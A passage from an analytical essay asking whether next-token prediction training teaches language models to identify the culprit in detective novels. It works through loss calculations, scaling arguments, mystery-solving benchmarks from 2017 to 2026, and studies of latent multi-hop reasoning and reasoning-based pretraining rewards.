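A model that infers the culprit also loses 1 bit on the first cue. If that cue points to the doctor, the model gives him a probability of 0.9 of being the culprit. The probability that the next cue also points to him is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the expected loss on that cue is 0.68 bits. After two cues against the doctor, his probability is almost 0.99, and the expected loss approaches 0.47 bits, the expected loss per cue for someone who already knows the culprit.

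Over all 20 cues, such a model loses at most 10.4 bits on average. Someone who already knew the culprit would lose 20 × 0.469 = 9.4 bits, and having to find out which of two people did it can't add more than 1 bit. The model therefore saves at least 9.6 bits before the detective says anything. It then saves almost 1 bit more on the name itself, because by then it gives the right name a probability of nearly 1. More than nine tenths of the reward for inferring the culprit therefore comes from words other than the name.

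This is a good answer to the complaint that a revealing word occurs only once in a book. But the result depends heavily on the cues being reliable, and a mystery writer tries to make them unreliable. If each cue is right only 60 per cent of the time, the model saves just 0.16 bits on all 20 cues together and 0.42 on the name. Such cues barely help the model predict the rest of the text, but going with the majority of them, and guessing when they are evenly split, would still identify the culprit in 81 per cent of books.

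The example also doesn't require deduction. The 20 cues might be whether the author calls the doctor's smile thin or kind, whether the doctor leaves rooms abruptly, and whether the narrator avoids his thoughts. A model can learn that these details go together without connecting them to a murder. It needs an internal quantity that records how the author treats the doctor, and "guilty" is only one possible meaning of that quantity. A model like this would predict the name well, but its prediction would probably stay the same if the porter said the train had run on time.

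Solving the mystery would help a model more in predicting the detective's explanation than in predicting the culprit's name. The explanation may run to thousands of words about a moved chair, a hidden machine and a faked telephone call, and a reader who has worked out the method can anticipate much of it. If the explanation is 5,000 tokens long and a model that has solved the case saves 0.05 bits on each, it saves 250 bits in total, about 120 times as much as on the culprit's name. Of all the rewards for solving the mystery, this one depends most directly on understanding the crime.

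The assumed 0.05 bits may be far too high, though. Once Poirot has said that the chair was hiding something, even a model that hadn't solved the mystery can use his words to predict the next sentence, so solving it beforehand may help only with the first mention of each fact. And training can reward a model for connecting the explanation with the clues only if both are in its context window.

### The last fractions of a bit

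Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, argues that small reductions in loss like these are exactly where intelligence is found. It gives rough figures for a model's loss per character as training proceeds. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is brings the loss down to about 5, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. By about 2 bits, the model's sentences have begun to make sense.

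After that, the mistakes become rarer and harder to correct. In Gwern's example, a model that doesn't know whether to call Janelle "he" or "she" makes an obvious error, but knowing would lower its average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Calling someone dead ten sentences after saying they are alive adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits and thinks that the remaining gap, of more than 0.4 bits, contains everything that models still fail to grasp, with the last bits requiring the deepest understanding. One of his examples, a dozen people scheming for power as they talk over dinner, is close to a detective novel.

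On Gwern's scale, the murderer's name is a very deep bit. If a token averages four characters, saving 2.07 bits over a novel comes to about 5 millionths of a bit per character. The gap Gwern describes between models and people is nearly 80,000 times as large, so a model could close almost all of it and still be unable to name a murderer.

The argument shows what an ideal predictor would have to know, but not how close training will come to producing one. Gwern writes that the idea long struck him as a magic trick, because training might require more text than exists, or a model might keep absorbing facts and surface patterns without ever learning to reason. GPT-3's success persuaded him that these doubts were mistaken. But GPT-3's context window was too short to hold a novel, so its success can't have shown that training teaches a model to solve novel-length mysteries.

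In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nost (2021) accepts that loss will keep falling and that perfect prediction would require most human abilities, but disputes that any feasible increase in model size will achieve it. The abilities people care about might affect only the last small part of the loss, and researchers would need far larger test sets to distinguish that part from noise. Working out the murderer's name is a good candidate for such an ability. He also points out that training rewards predicting how a text continues rather than being right. If the author's solution is flawed, a model still lowers its loss by predicting the author's culprit.

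The post is an unfinished draft, and nost later said he no longer endorsed all of it. He expected larger models to add no fundamentally new strengths, which now looks too pessimistic. But current models have also had training that rewards reasoning before they answer, so we can't tell from their progress what text prediction alone could have achieved.

The quantization model helps explain why both writers have a point. Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.083 for the first six Pythia models. At that value, a model that learns ten times as many skills lowers its reducible loss by only about 17 per cent. A small improvement in loss can therefore come with many new abilities, as Gwern says, and Interconnects' *metaphors for what scaling may solve* makes the same point about getting the last few tokens right. But learning ten times as many skills takes about 12 times as much data, and the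 model learns the rarest ones last. If solving mysteries is among the rarest, as nost would suspect, a model may run out of training text before learning it.

### How many mysteries would be enough?

In one version of the quantization model, a network learns a skill only after seeing a certain number of examples that require it. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, of which one in 10,000 comes from detective novels. At 100,000 tokens each, that is 15,000 novels. If 5 per cent of them appear in sequences long enough to include both the clues and the ending, the model gets 750 chances to connect them. It would learn the skill if that took 500 examples, but not if it took 5,000.

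Nobody has measured that threshold for solving mysteries, and the theory behind it is disputed. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) still attributes the steady improvement of larger models to increasingly rare features in natural data. But *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training. Its alternative, the Domino model, seems to fit published results better in this respect, though not completely. Models may therefore learn rare skills sooner than the calculation suggests. They may also need far fewer examples of a skill if they have already learned most of what it involves from other texts.

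Training pushes a model towards solving mysteries, since a model that could solve them would have a slightly lower loss. The push is very weak at the culprit's name and probably stronger in the detective's explanation. It is strongest for general skills that mysteries share with other writing. A model that learns those skills might well become competent at solving mysteries, but it might instead learn to recognise how authors treat their villains. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that prediction training *will* produce the ability to work from clues to a culprit.

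GPT-4's better overall text prediction, which Sutskever cited in 2023, can't close this gap. In our illustrative novel, a 1 per cent reduction in average loss saves 3,000 bits, about 1,450 times as many as solving the mystery saves on the murderer's name. A new model could improve by that much by predicting ordinary words better, without being any better at naming the murderer.

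## How well do language models identify culprits?

Researchers have been giving models mysteries to solve since at least 2017, and the scores have risen a lot. On one set of short puzzles, OpenAI's models once scored close to chance, and the best recent model does better than the average person. But all of these tests differ from Sutskever's scene in ways that affect what a good score means.

### Results up to 2024

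In the earliest of these tests, Frermann, Cohen and Lapata (2017, *Whodunnit?*) trained a small neural network on most of the 59 cases in 39 episodes of the American television series *CSI: Crime Scene Investigation*. The network received the script one sentence at a time, with images and sound from the episode, and judged whether each sentence mentioned the culprit. Three postgraduate students did the same task as they watched. In an average case, about 13 per cent of sentences mention the culprit, so about 13 per cent of sentences marked at random would be correct.

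In the last tenth of an episode, 60 per cent of the sentences that the network marked as mentioning the culprit did so, compared with 85 per cent for the students. The network made its first correct guess after 141 sentences on average, and the students after 423. Its early success is less impressive because it marked sentences freely from the start, and about three in five of its guesses over whole episodes were wrong. In an episode about a suicide, the student realised two thirds of the way through that there was no culprit, but the network kept identifying one until the end. Frermann and colleagues suspect it had learned that *CSI* episodes usually finish by discussing the culprit.

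For *True Detective*, Del and Fishel (2022) collected 191 written puzzles from 5 Minute Mystery, a website where people try to solve short mysteries. The puzzles average 1,200 words, and almost all offer four or five possible answers, so random guessing would be right 24 per cent of the time. The stories typically stop when a character announces that they know the answer, before any explanation, which avoids a likely problem with Gupta's WHODUNIT test.

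Visitors to the website solved 47 per cent of the puzzles on average, counting only their first attempts, and the ten best solved 80 to 90 per cent. Two versions of GPT-3.5 scored between 26 and 29 per cent. GPT-4, which Del and Fishel added later, scored 27 per cent when it had to answer at once and 38 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning first. It scored 83 per cent when they gave it the puzzle author's solution as well, but this measures reading more than detection, since the solution explains who did it. The 17 per cent it still got wrong suggests that some of the puzzles are confusing, and Del and Fishel accept that some may be badly constructed.

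The human average of 47 per cent is an undemanding standard. The website tells authors to write for American readers in the sixth to eighth grades, roughly 11 to 14 years old, and some of the visitors may have been schoolchildren. Leelawat and Griffin, who reviewed earlier detective tests for their own study, point out that the age and education of the people who produced this average are unknown.

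*MuSR* (2023) generates its murder mysteries automatically. The murderer has a means, a motive and an opportunity, while an innocent suspect has only two of these and a merely suspicious fact, such as belonging to a gang. The generator then elaborates on these facts, for example by explaining how somebody got a key to the study. With two suspects, a random guess is right 50 per cent of the time. A model that checks each suspect for means, motive and opportunity is working from clues to a culprit, but few novelists would follow this rule so strictly.

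*DetectiveQA* (2024) comes closest to Sutskever's example in length. It tests models on questions about the puzzles in English and Chinese detective novels of 100,000 to 250,000 words, and scores their reasoning as well as their answers. All the novels belong to the "orthodox" school, in which readers get the same evidence as the detective. This makes premise 1, that the clues determine who did it, much more plausible than for detective fiction in general. But the novels predate the test, so a model's training data may reveal how they end.

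### What solving a puzzle takes

The *True Detective* puzzles vary a lot in difficulty. One of the easier ones is *The Easter Egg Mystery*, by Tom Fowler, which 61 per cent of visitors solved. It works like a whodunit, though it has no crime. Karen Sheldon is helping at a church egg hunt and has hidden a golden egg behind the largest tree in the field, an old oak in the far left corner. Only she and another mother, Karla, know where it is. At the end, Karla says that one of five children has found the egg and asks Karen to guess which.

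A careful solver would work out where each child was. Cole stayed by the shrubbery in the middle of the field. Rachel said she was going to the rock pile, to the right of the shrubbery, and Justin spent the hunt at a sand pit in the far right corner. Anna was upset near the end because she had found so few eggs, and then stayed close to Karla. Lizzie's position comes up only once, when Karla mentions that she had to run over to warn Lizzie about dead branches on the big oak. Karen was indoors for part of the hunt, so she asks whether any children changed sides while she was away. Karla says no, and Karen names Lizzie.

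The decisive clue looks like a remark about safety. To use it, the solver has to remember where Karen hid the egg and realise that the tree with the dead branches is the same tree. The story also has a false trail, in which Rachel tells her mother that she expects to find the golden egg at the rock pile. A program that picked the child mentioned closest to the words "golden egg" might well choose Rachel.

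But a slightly different shortcut gives the right answer. Lizzie is the only child the story places near the oak, so a program could match the word "oak" in the two passages and name her without tracking the other children or understanding Karen's question. The right answer therefore doesn't show that a model followed the whole argument. The argument also isn't a proof, since Lizzie could have stood under the oak without finding the egg. That she found it is just the best explanation of the events in the story. Researchers call this kind of inference abductive reasoning, and several of the mystery tests are designed to measure it.

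### Cases revealed step by step

Leelawat and Griffin made the most careful comparison of people and models, using eleven cases from the board game *Watson & Holmes*, in which players collect clues by visiting locations. The cases average 2,900 words. The publisher has not put the texts online or sold them in digital form, so Leelawat and Griffin think it unlikely that any model trained on them.

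A case begins with an introduction of about 600 words, a set of questions and a list of about 15 locations. The player answers the questions after reading the introduction, then chooses a location, reads its text and answers them again, repeating this until they have visited every location. Before each answer, a model receives all the text revealed so far but not its own previous answers. When GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 chose their own routes, these resembled the students' routes about as much as the students' routes resembled one another.

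The player writes the answers with no options to choose from, so random guessing would score close to zero. GPT-4.1 graded each answer from 0 to 3. On a set of trial answers, it gave the same grade as a human marker 87 per cent of the time, and human markers agreed with each other 89 per cent of the time.

The eleven cases have 37 questions, and the results don't separate questions about who the culprit is from the rest. In the game's tutorial case, for example, the player has to work out exactly how John Bont died by connecting the foam around his mouth, a puncture wound in his chest, and a recent purchase of strychnine and a medical kit. Strychnine is so bitter that he could hardly have swallowed it without noticing, so somebody must have injected it.

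The human players were five computer science undergraduates at University College London, who typically took about an hour per case. Leelawat and Griffin paid them by the hour and doubled the payment for the best performance on each case.

| Player | Average score during the case | Score at the end | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average student | 1.02 | 1.83 | 1.43 |
| Best student | 1.29 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
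| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.05 | 1.86 | 1.45 |
| GPT-5 | 1.79 | 2.41 | 2.10 |
| o3-pro | 1.81 | 2.46 | 2.14 |

The overall score is the average of the other two. GPT-4.1 did about as well as the average student, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3-pro beat all five students. Leelawat and Griffin estimate that GPT-5 would outscore 98 per cent of such students, but this estimate is based on only five people, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 86 to 100 per cent.

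GPT-5's advantage over the best student came mostly from answering well early. It led by 0.5 points on average during the case but only 0.11 at the end, and with so few questions, the final lead could easily be due to chance. It was already ahead of the average student after the introduction alone. Leelawat and Griffin describe its early answers as bold leaps from several slight clues that people easily miss.

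That may be right, but a model that has learned how Sherlock Holmes stories usually go would also make good guesses before seeing most of the evidence. GPT-5's early lead was larger on questions that depended more on induction, which means generalising from previous observations. Those observations could be details in the introduction or hundreds of other detective stories, so the finding fits both explanations. The evidence for real detection is better at the end of a case, when the model has all the clues and must give specific answers about a story it has probably never seen.

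Over nine months of 2025, the best model scores on this test rose from the bottom quarter of the estimated human range to about the top 5 per cent. Leelawat and Griffin attribute about half of the gain to steady progress and half to the arrival of reasoning models, which developers have trained to work through a problem before answering. This extra training makes it harder to credit the high scores to text prediction alone. Even GPT-4.1, which lacks it, is not a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text.

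Compared with the students, both GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 did worse on longer cases, although even the longest, at about 4,000 words, was well within their context windows. Eleven cases are too few to establish how steep the decline is. But a 75,000-word novel is about 26 times as long as the average case, so a high score on this test is weak evidence that a model could identify the culprit in a novel.

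### Newer models on older puzzles

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, on a sample of 50 *True Detective* puzzles as part of a larger study of abductive reasoning. Each model tried every puzzle three times in each format. The best score was 73.3 per cent, nearly twice GPT-4's score and well above the human average of 47 per cent.

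With only 50 puzzles, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, but even the lower end of that range is above the human average. A bigger concern is that the newer models may have trained on some of the stories and their solutions. 5 Minute Mystery had been running for about 14 years when Del and Fishel collected the puzzles, and they released the collection publicly. Salimi and colleagues do not list memorisation among their study's limitations.

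They also tested Jev, a commercial system from TypeSafe AI that chooses between given answers but does not generate text. It did about as well as good language models at choosing explanations for short everyday events, scoring 88 per cent on one test, but it scored only 36 per cent on *True Detective*. If memory doesn't account for the difference, this suggests that quickly judging which answer sounds plausible isn't enough for these puzzles, and that the better models were combining clues from different parts of the story.

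### Right clues, wrong name

One puzzle that Salimi and colleagues examine is a murder in a department store. Leon, a salesman, last notices Louis Murphy alive at 10:36, when Louis walks from the mirror back to his dressing room. At 11:10, Leon finds him stabbed to death there. There are four suspects.

| Suspect | Movements |
|---|---|
| Ed Puckett | Leaves the fitting room by 10:25 and wanders around the shoe department |
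| Gene Roberts | Starts browsing at 10:25 and leaves without trying anything on |
| George Whitley | Comes over from the shoe department at 10:50 and is with Leon at the cash register until after 11:00 |
| Justin Tanner | Takes a sweater into the fitting room at 10:45 and leaves the department at 11:04 without buying it |

The answer is Justin, the only suspect whom the story places in the fitting room after 10:36. A solver has to work out when Louis was last known to be alive and compare everyone else's movements with that time. Ed is the main distraction because he also used the fitting room, but he left while Louis was still alive. Like the egg puzzle, this one requires the reader to trust what the witness noticed. Ed could have gone back while Leon was busy, but according to the story, Leon always knew where his customers were.

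In the attempt that Salimi and colleagues reproduce, GPT-5.6-Luna found most of this. Its written reasoning places Louis alive at 10:36, gives the times when Justin entered and left, and calls him "a likely suspect". It then raises the possibility that this is a red herring, mentions a need to check the security footage, and gives Ed as the answer. Salimi and colleagues used a second language model as a judge, which rated three of the four reasoning steps as helpful. But none explicitly ruled anybody in or out.

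The experimenters' instructions may have contributed to the mistake. They included a hint that the obvious reading of these puzzles is usually wrong, which is a convention of detective fiction. But Justin, the culprit, is the obvious suspect once the times are in order, so a model that followed the hint might have abandoned the right answer.

In this case, the model scored zero despite understanding a good deal. Another of their examples, from *MuSR*, is supposed to show the opposite, a right answer after poor reasoning. Somebody has killed a dancer named Nathaniel with a blowgun dart, and the suspects are Homer and his star pupil, Clara. The generated story carelessly calls Homer a janitor at the beginning and Nathaniel's financial adviser later. Gemini-3.8-Flash spent some of its reasoning trying to reconcile the two jobs, and the judge marked its first three steps as harmful.

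Salimi and colleagues also dismiss the model's last step as unhelpful speculation, but it contains the decisive point. The model wrote that nothing in the story placed Homer near the dance studio, and under *MuSR*'s rule, a suspect with no opportunity is innocent. The evidence pointed to Clara, who was near the studio, had practised with darts and believed that Nathaniel had stolen her necklace. The model named Clara, and its reasoning seems better than its marks suggest. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically evaluate the judge's quality.

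The same model can also reach different conclusions about the same puzzle. In a story about a missing book, GPT-5.6-Luna named a boy called Rusty as the culprit on one attempt and Uncle Ezra, the right answer, on another. When it chose Rusty, it treated a note in the book's sixteenth chapter as decisive because he had shown an interest in that chapter. It based the correct answer on who had controlled the hiding place and arranged the distractions. Both answers used evidence from the story, so a model can use the clues and still be wrong if it gives one of them too much weight.

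A mystery reader also has to drop a favourite suspect when new evidence clears them. In another part of the study, models received evidence about a cyberattack in four to six batches and named the responsible group after each one. In 78.5 per cent of the 400 trials, the model gave the same name every time. It changed a wrong first answer to a right final one in only seven trials.

On *Watson & Holmes*, by contrast, answers generally improved as the models received more evidence. One possible reason is that those models started afresh each time, while the models in the cyberattack test could read their earlier answers, which may have made them less likely to reconsider. But the tasks differ in many other ways, for example because identifying a hacking group takes specialised knowledge and the experimenters had turned off the models' built-in reasoning where they could. A direct test would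 be to give a model the same mystery in stages, with and without its earlier answers.

### What the scores measure

Most of these tests give an instruction-trained model a direct question, which makes it clear that there is a culprit and often lists the suspects. In Sutskever's scene, the model has only the text of the novel. The text also makes it fairly clear that someone is guilty, but the model has to work out who the suspects are.

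A list of options can make a task much easier. Salimi and colleagues tested models on short everyday stories. The models chose the right explanation from a list 84.5 per cent of the time on average, but wrote an acceptable one only 38.2 per cent of the time. The drop would probably be smaller for culprits, because the suspects' names are already in the story and a judge can check a name more easily than an explanation.

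Accuracy also fell for every model, by 10.6 points on average, when the instructions allowed more than one answer. Some of the right answers in the single-choice format may therefore have been narrow preferences between two candidates. The published accuracy scores count a narrow preference for the right suspect the same as near certainty. If the models gave a probability for each suspect, log loss would score them by how much probability they gave the culprit.

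We can still estimate roughly how much those scores would reduce a model's loss at the revealing word. Suppose a puzzle has four suspects, and a model that is right 73 per cent of the time always gives its top suspect a probability of 0.73 and divides the rest equally. Its average loss is 1.27 bits, compared with 2 bits for someone who considers all four equally likely. GPT-4's accuracy of 38 per cent would reduce the loss by only 0.06 bits from the same baseline. The newer score is therefore a large improvement by this measure too, provided that the model predicts the story as well as it answers questions about it.

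That condition is uncertain, partly because a model that answers a question can write out its reasoning first. GPT-4 scored 38 per cent when it did this and 27 per cent when it answered immediately. Answering immediately is closer to Sutskever's scene, although GPT-4 also had training beyond text prediction.

None of these tests measures how much probability a base model gives the culprit's name at the moment it is revealed. Wagner and colleagues describe no such measurement in their survey of detective fiction as a test for language systems. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), which reviews tests of this kind, reports that they mainly score final conclusions, such as the culprit's name, without requiring the model to select its evidence. The measurement may exist outside these two surveys, but it is not part of the usual evidence about models and mysteries.

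*Watson & Holmes* already contains most of the text needed for such a measurement. Each case has a written solution of about 600 words, in which Holmes might, for example, explain his reasoning to Watson. For cases with a culprit, experimenters could give a base model the introduction, the locations and the solution up to the culprit's name, then record the probability it assigns to that name.

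## Does it matter whether the model reasons in writing first?

Sutskever told Huang that asking a network to think out loud had proved "extremely effective for reasoning", but that it "remains to be seen just how far the basic neural network will go", according to the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*. In his detective novel example, the murderer's name is the next word, so the network has to work out the culprit internally, without thinking out loud first.

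GPT-5 and o3-pro, which did best on the *Watson & Holmes* cases, write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers improve this reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This extra training makes it hard to credit their scores to text prediction alone.

### An alibi in three steps

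Breaking the doctor's alibi in our earlier example takes three steps:

1. The doctor says he came on the train due at 9.20.
2. The porter says that train was half an hour early, so it arrived at 8.50.
3. The murder took place at nine, so the doctor was already there.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed series of layers. Each layer can use what the layers below it have computed, both for this token and for earlier ones. To break the alibi in a single pass, the network has to identify the doctor's train in one layer, use the train in a higher layer to pick out the porter's remark and get 8.50, and compare 8.50 with nine o'clock in a layer above that. If it identifies the train only near the top, it has no layers left for the other steps.

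The model can do some of this work before the last page. If it has already worked out which train the doctor took when it reaches the porter's remark, it can compute the arrival time there and use the result at later tokens. But a result that first appears in the 40th layer is available only to the 41st layer and above, even many chapters later. A longer book therefore lets the model do more computation in total, but not a longer chain of dependent steps.

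Writing removes that limit. Once the model has written that the doctor arrived at 8.50, even its lowest layer can use those words in the next step.

Theorists have proved that transformers can't solve certain problems without written steps. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, note that it is unclear how much this limit matters in practice for leading models, which have more than a hundred layers. Three steps should fit into a hundred layers, but it is less certain that training teaches a network to use its layers this way.

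A novel may supply some of the written steps. Poirot's speech at the end of *Ackroyd* is in effect a chain of thought that Christie wrote, and a model that reads it may need only one more step to name the culprit. A base model that continues the story from an earlier point can also write the detective's explanation before it reaches the name, and so benefit from written reasoning without any reinforcement learning.

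### Two facts and no notes

Researchers often study unwritten reasoning with questions that require combining two facts. For example, working out who was married to the performer of "Imagine" requires recalling that John Lennon performed the song and that his wife was Yoko Ono. Even when models can recall both facts, they often get such questions wrong unless they can write out the steps. A model can also answer correctly without combining the facts, because many training texts mention "Imagine" and Ono together. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer may have appeared together in training.

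Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on questions and answers that taught them, for example, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of these sets of facts, the training also included a question that required combining two facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born. The researchers then asked the same kind of question about 243 other sets. The models had learned the individual facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

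One possible cause, which can't be the whole explanation, is that the network stores the facts in the wrong order. It has to look up Russ's spouse in a lower layer than Hay's birthplace. If facts were scattered evenly over the layers, two of them would be in the right order half the time, and three would be in the right order one time in six, but the models' accuracy was far below 50 per cent. Forcing Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to store the first fact in lower layers than the second didn't help.

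The same model did better when only one of the facts was invented. For instance, Balesni and colleagues taught it a fictional person's favourite programming language, then asked who created that language, which it might know from its original training. Without writing out its reasoning first, it answered about 20 per cent of such questions correctly. It knew over 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones, so it combined the two correctly in roughly three in ten of the cases where it knew both.

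Two studies from 2026 suggest that a model learns to combine stored facts without writing out the steps only if its training has required it to. For *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. One model correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about single facts, but only about 1 per cent of questions that combined two facts, such as when somebody's friend was born. The researchers then added training texts that combined two facts about some of the people. Accuracy on new two-fact questions about those people rose to as much as 78 per cent, but for everyone else it stayed at 1 or 2 per cent. Accuracy on three-fact questions also stayed at that level for everybody, although none of the added texts combined three facts.

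The wording of the added texts also mattered. Accuracy rose greatly with texts that left out the friend's name, so that the model had to find it, but texts that included the name did not raise it on their own. This may limit what a model can learn from detective novels, since a detective's explanation usually spells out every intermediate step. A model trained on such explanations may learn to write out the steps but not to answer without writing them.

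In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on artificial symbols and examined its internal computation. The model could answer new questions that combined two facts if the second fact had been the second step of a question in training, but not if that fact had appeared only on its own. In both cases, the model had found the intermediate answer by the fifth layer. But when it learned a fact on its own, its lower layers found the answer and its upper layers only had to convert it into output, so the upper layers never learned to use that fact as a second step.

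Zhang and colleagues fixed the fault by sending the result of the first pass through the same layers again. The model could then answer all types of two-fact question. Reasoning in writing has a similar effect, because it also feeds an intermediate answer back into the first layer.

These failures all involve facts that a network stored during training. The clues in an unfamiliar novel are in the text itself, which makes them much easier to combine. When Balesni and colleagues put the facts about eleven invented couples into the prompt in random order, Llama 3 8B could answer some of the two-fact questions without extra training or writing out its reasoning first. The network had access to both facts at once instead of having to retrieve one after the other. A model reading a mystery has the same advantage, but working out the doctor's alibi takes one more step than those questions, and the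 clues are several chapters apart and don't look like clues.

The evidence for leading models is less controlled. Balesni and colleagues also tested such models on real-world facts and found that they did better when they wrote out their steps, though the gap seemed to narrow as models grew. They cite a study that traced the internal computation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found genuine two-step reasoning alongside shortcuts. Some commercial models can therefore draw inferences in a single pass. These experiments don't show how many steps the newest models can manage, especially over the length of a novel.

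### Rewarding thoughts that predict the text

If written reasoning helps a model find the culprit, it should also help the model predict the culprit's name. Several research groups have used this idea to build training methods that reward reasoning when it helps a model predict ordinary text.

An early example is *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024), which trained Mistral 7B, a base model. After every token, the model writes several short thoughts that aren't part of the text. It then predicts the next few tokens using a blend of its predictions with and without each thought. Training rewards thoughts that make the real continuation more probable than the other thoughts do on average, so the model becomes more likely to write them.

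The thoughts made little difference to the average token, but helped more with difficult ones, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. In one example, the text includes a question about what forms when magnesium reacts with nitrogen. The model began to write out the reaction in its thought, which helped it predict that the next step was to heat the metal. After this training on mathematical web pages, the model's accuracy rose from 5.9 to 10.9 per cent on school maths problems and from 36.3 to 47.2 per cent on a test of common sense. Training on more general web text produced smaller gains, to 8.1 and 42.6 per cent.

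In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a simpler reward. Their model writes a chain of thought and then gives a final prediction. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 if it doesn't. They started with a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason in writing and trained it on competition maths problems and their solutions, leaving out the tokens that were easy to predict. The table shows how often different models predicted the next token correctly in similar texts. Even the "easy" group excludes the most predictable tokens.

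| Model and method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, predicting at once | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Original model, reasoning first | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After the new training, reasoning first | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

The gains were 3 to 4 percentage points in each group, a relative improvement of 8 per cent on easy tokens and 16 per cent on hard ones. But no model in the comparison received ordinary next-token training on the same problems, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the material. *Quiet-STaR* is stronger evidence on this point, because Zelikman and colleagues included a model trained on the same web pages without thoughts.

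Before the new training, reasoning in writing first made the model's predictions far worse. The model had learned to solve problems, which is a different task from guessing how somebody else's solution continues. A reasoning model that is good at naming the culprit might therefore be poor at predicting the detective's next word.

A reward of 1 or 0 also differs from log loss. In the second four-suspect example, where D has a probability of 0.44 and C has 0.375, this reward trains a model to name D and gives it no credit for considering C nearly as likely. *RLP* (2025) comes closer to log loss by rewarding a thought for how much it raises the log-probability of the real next token compared with not thinking. A thought that raised the culprit's probability from 1/6 to 0.7 would earn 2.07 bits, while no thought could earn more than 0.015 bits on a comma that already had a probability of 0.99.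 *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model reason about the whole next segment of a text instead of a single token.

### Predicting the next chapter of a novel

The closest of these experiments to Sutskever's example uses whole novels. For *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) collected 30 books published in 2024 or later, so that models were unlikely to have memorised them. A 7-billion-parameter model reads information about the story so far, reasons about it and writes a plan for the next chapter. A frozen copy of the model then predicts the real chapter with and without the plan. The reward depends on the percentage by which the plan lowers perplexity (2 to the power of the average loss in bits).

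In preliminary tests, the plans made the predictions 0.06 per cent worse on average. After training, plans for books the model had not trained on lowered perplexity by 0.60 per cent for historical fiction, 0.91 for romance, 1.11 for fantasy and 1.68 for science fiction. Those figures are averages over all tokens, so they don't show which words the model predicted better.

These gains are larger than they look. A 1.68 per cent reduction in perplexity saves about 0.024 bits per token, or 49 bits over a 2,000-token chapter, whereas identifying the murderer would save only 2.07 bits on the name. If a plan improved only the prediction of that name, it would lower the chapter's perplexity by 0.07 per cent, just above the 0.05 per cent at which Gurung and Lapata begin to give a reward. In a 5,000-token chapter, the reduction would be too small for a reward.

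The experiment also gives the model much of what a mystery reader has to infer. The model receives a sketch of the entire story and a synopsis of the chapter it has to plan. In the synopsis for one chapter of Liz Moore's *The God of the Woods*, one of the books used, Peter tells Carl his son is missing. The model only has to work out how the author will tell these events. Gurung and Lapata also left out the last chapters of each book, where a detective would normally reveal the culprit. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) uses the same task and gives the model the same kinds of information. A version for detective novels would have to leave out the sketch and the synopsis, and use the chapter that reveals the culprit.

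### Does written reasoning help Sutskever's case?

These results support Sutskever's belief that inference improves prediction, especially of difficult words. Zelikman and colleagues point out that thoughts can't help an optimal language model, because its probabilities are already right. Real models do benefit from thoughts, so their immediate predictions must be missing something they could have inferred from the text. A murderer's name is plausibly one example, since GPT-4 solved more short mysteries when it wrote out its reasoning.

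But the model could reason about what texts of that kind usually say, rather than about the crime. In a sample published by Dong and colleagues, the model predicts the word after "we can go over some" in a lesson about vectors. It reasons from common phrases and from what educational texts usually offer at that point, such as steps or examples. With a detective novel, a model that reasoned this way might write that the most suspicious character is never guilty, and earn its reward without using any of the clues.

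The gains also pose a problem for the claim that training on text prediction will produce the necessary understanding. If ordinary training had taught models to make these inferences in a single pass, writing them out would add little. Mistral 7B solved 5.9 per cent of the school maths problems when it answered at once. When it wrote out its steps eight times for each problem and the most common answer was used, it solved 40.6 per cent of a sample of 128. Voting accounts for some of that difference, but probably not most of it.

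Yet Mistral 7B is a base model, so it learned to write those steps by predicting text. This is good evidence that next-token prediction can teach a model to reason, at least about school maths. What the model learned helped mostly when it could write out its steps, which Sutskever's scene doesn't allow. He may be right that text prediction teaches reasoning, but his example tests for it at a point where the model can't use much of what it has learned.

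Further training may move some of that reasoning into the single pass. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains a model in stages, starting with written thoughts and ending with ordinary next-token prediction. A model trained this way on mysteries might name the culprit at once, as in Sutskever's scene, but part of that ability would come from reinforcement learning.

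## What would show that a model used the clues?

The culprit's name alone doesn't show how a model arrived at it, even if the model wrote pages of reasoning first. The model can get the name from genre conventions, memory or the detective's explanation. A cruder method would also work, in principle, for every mystery anyone could write.

### A machine that looks up the answer

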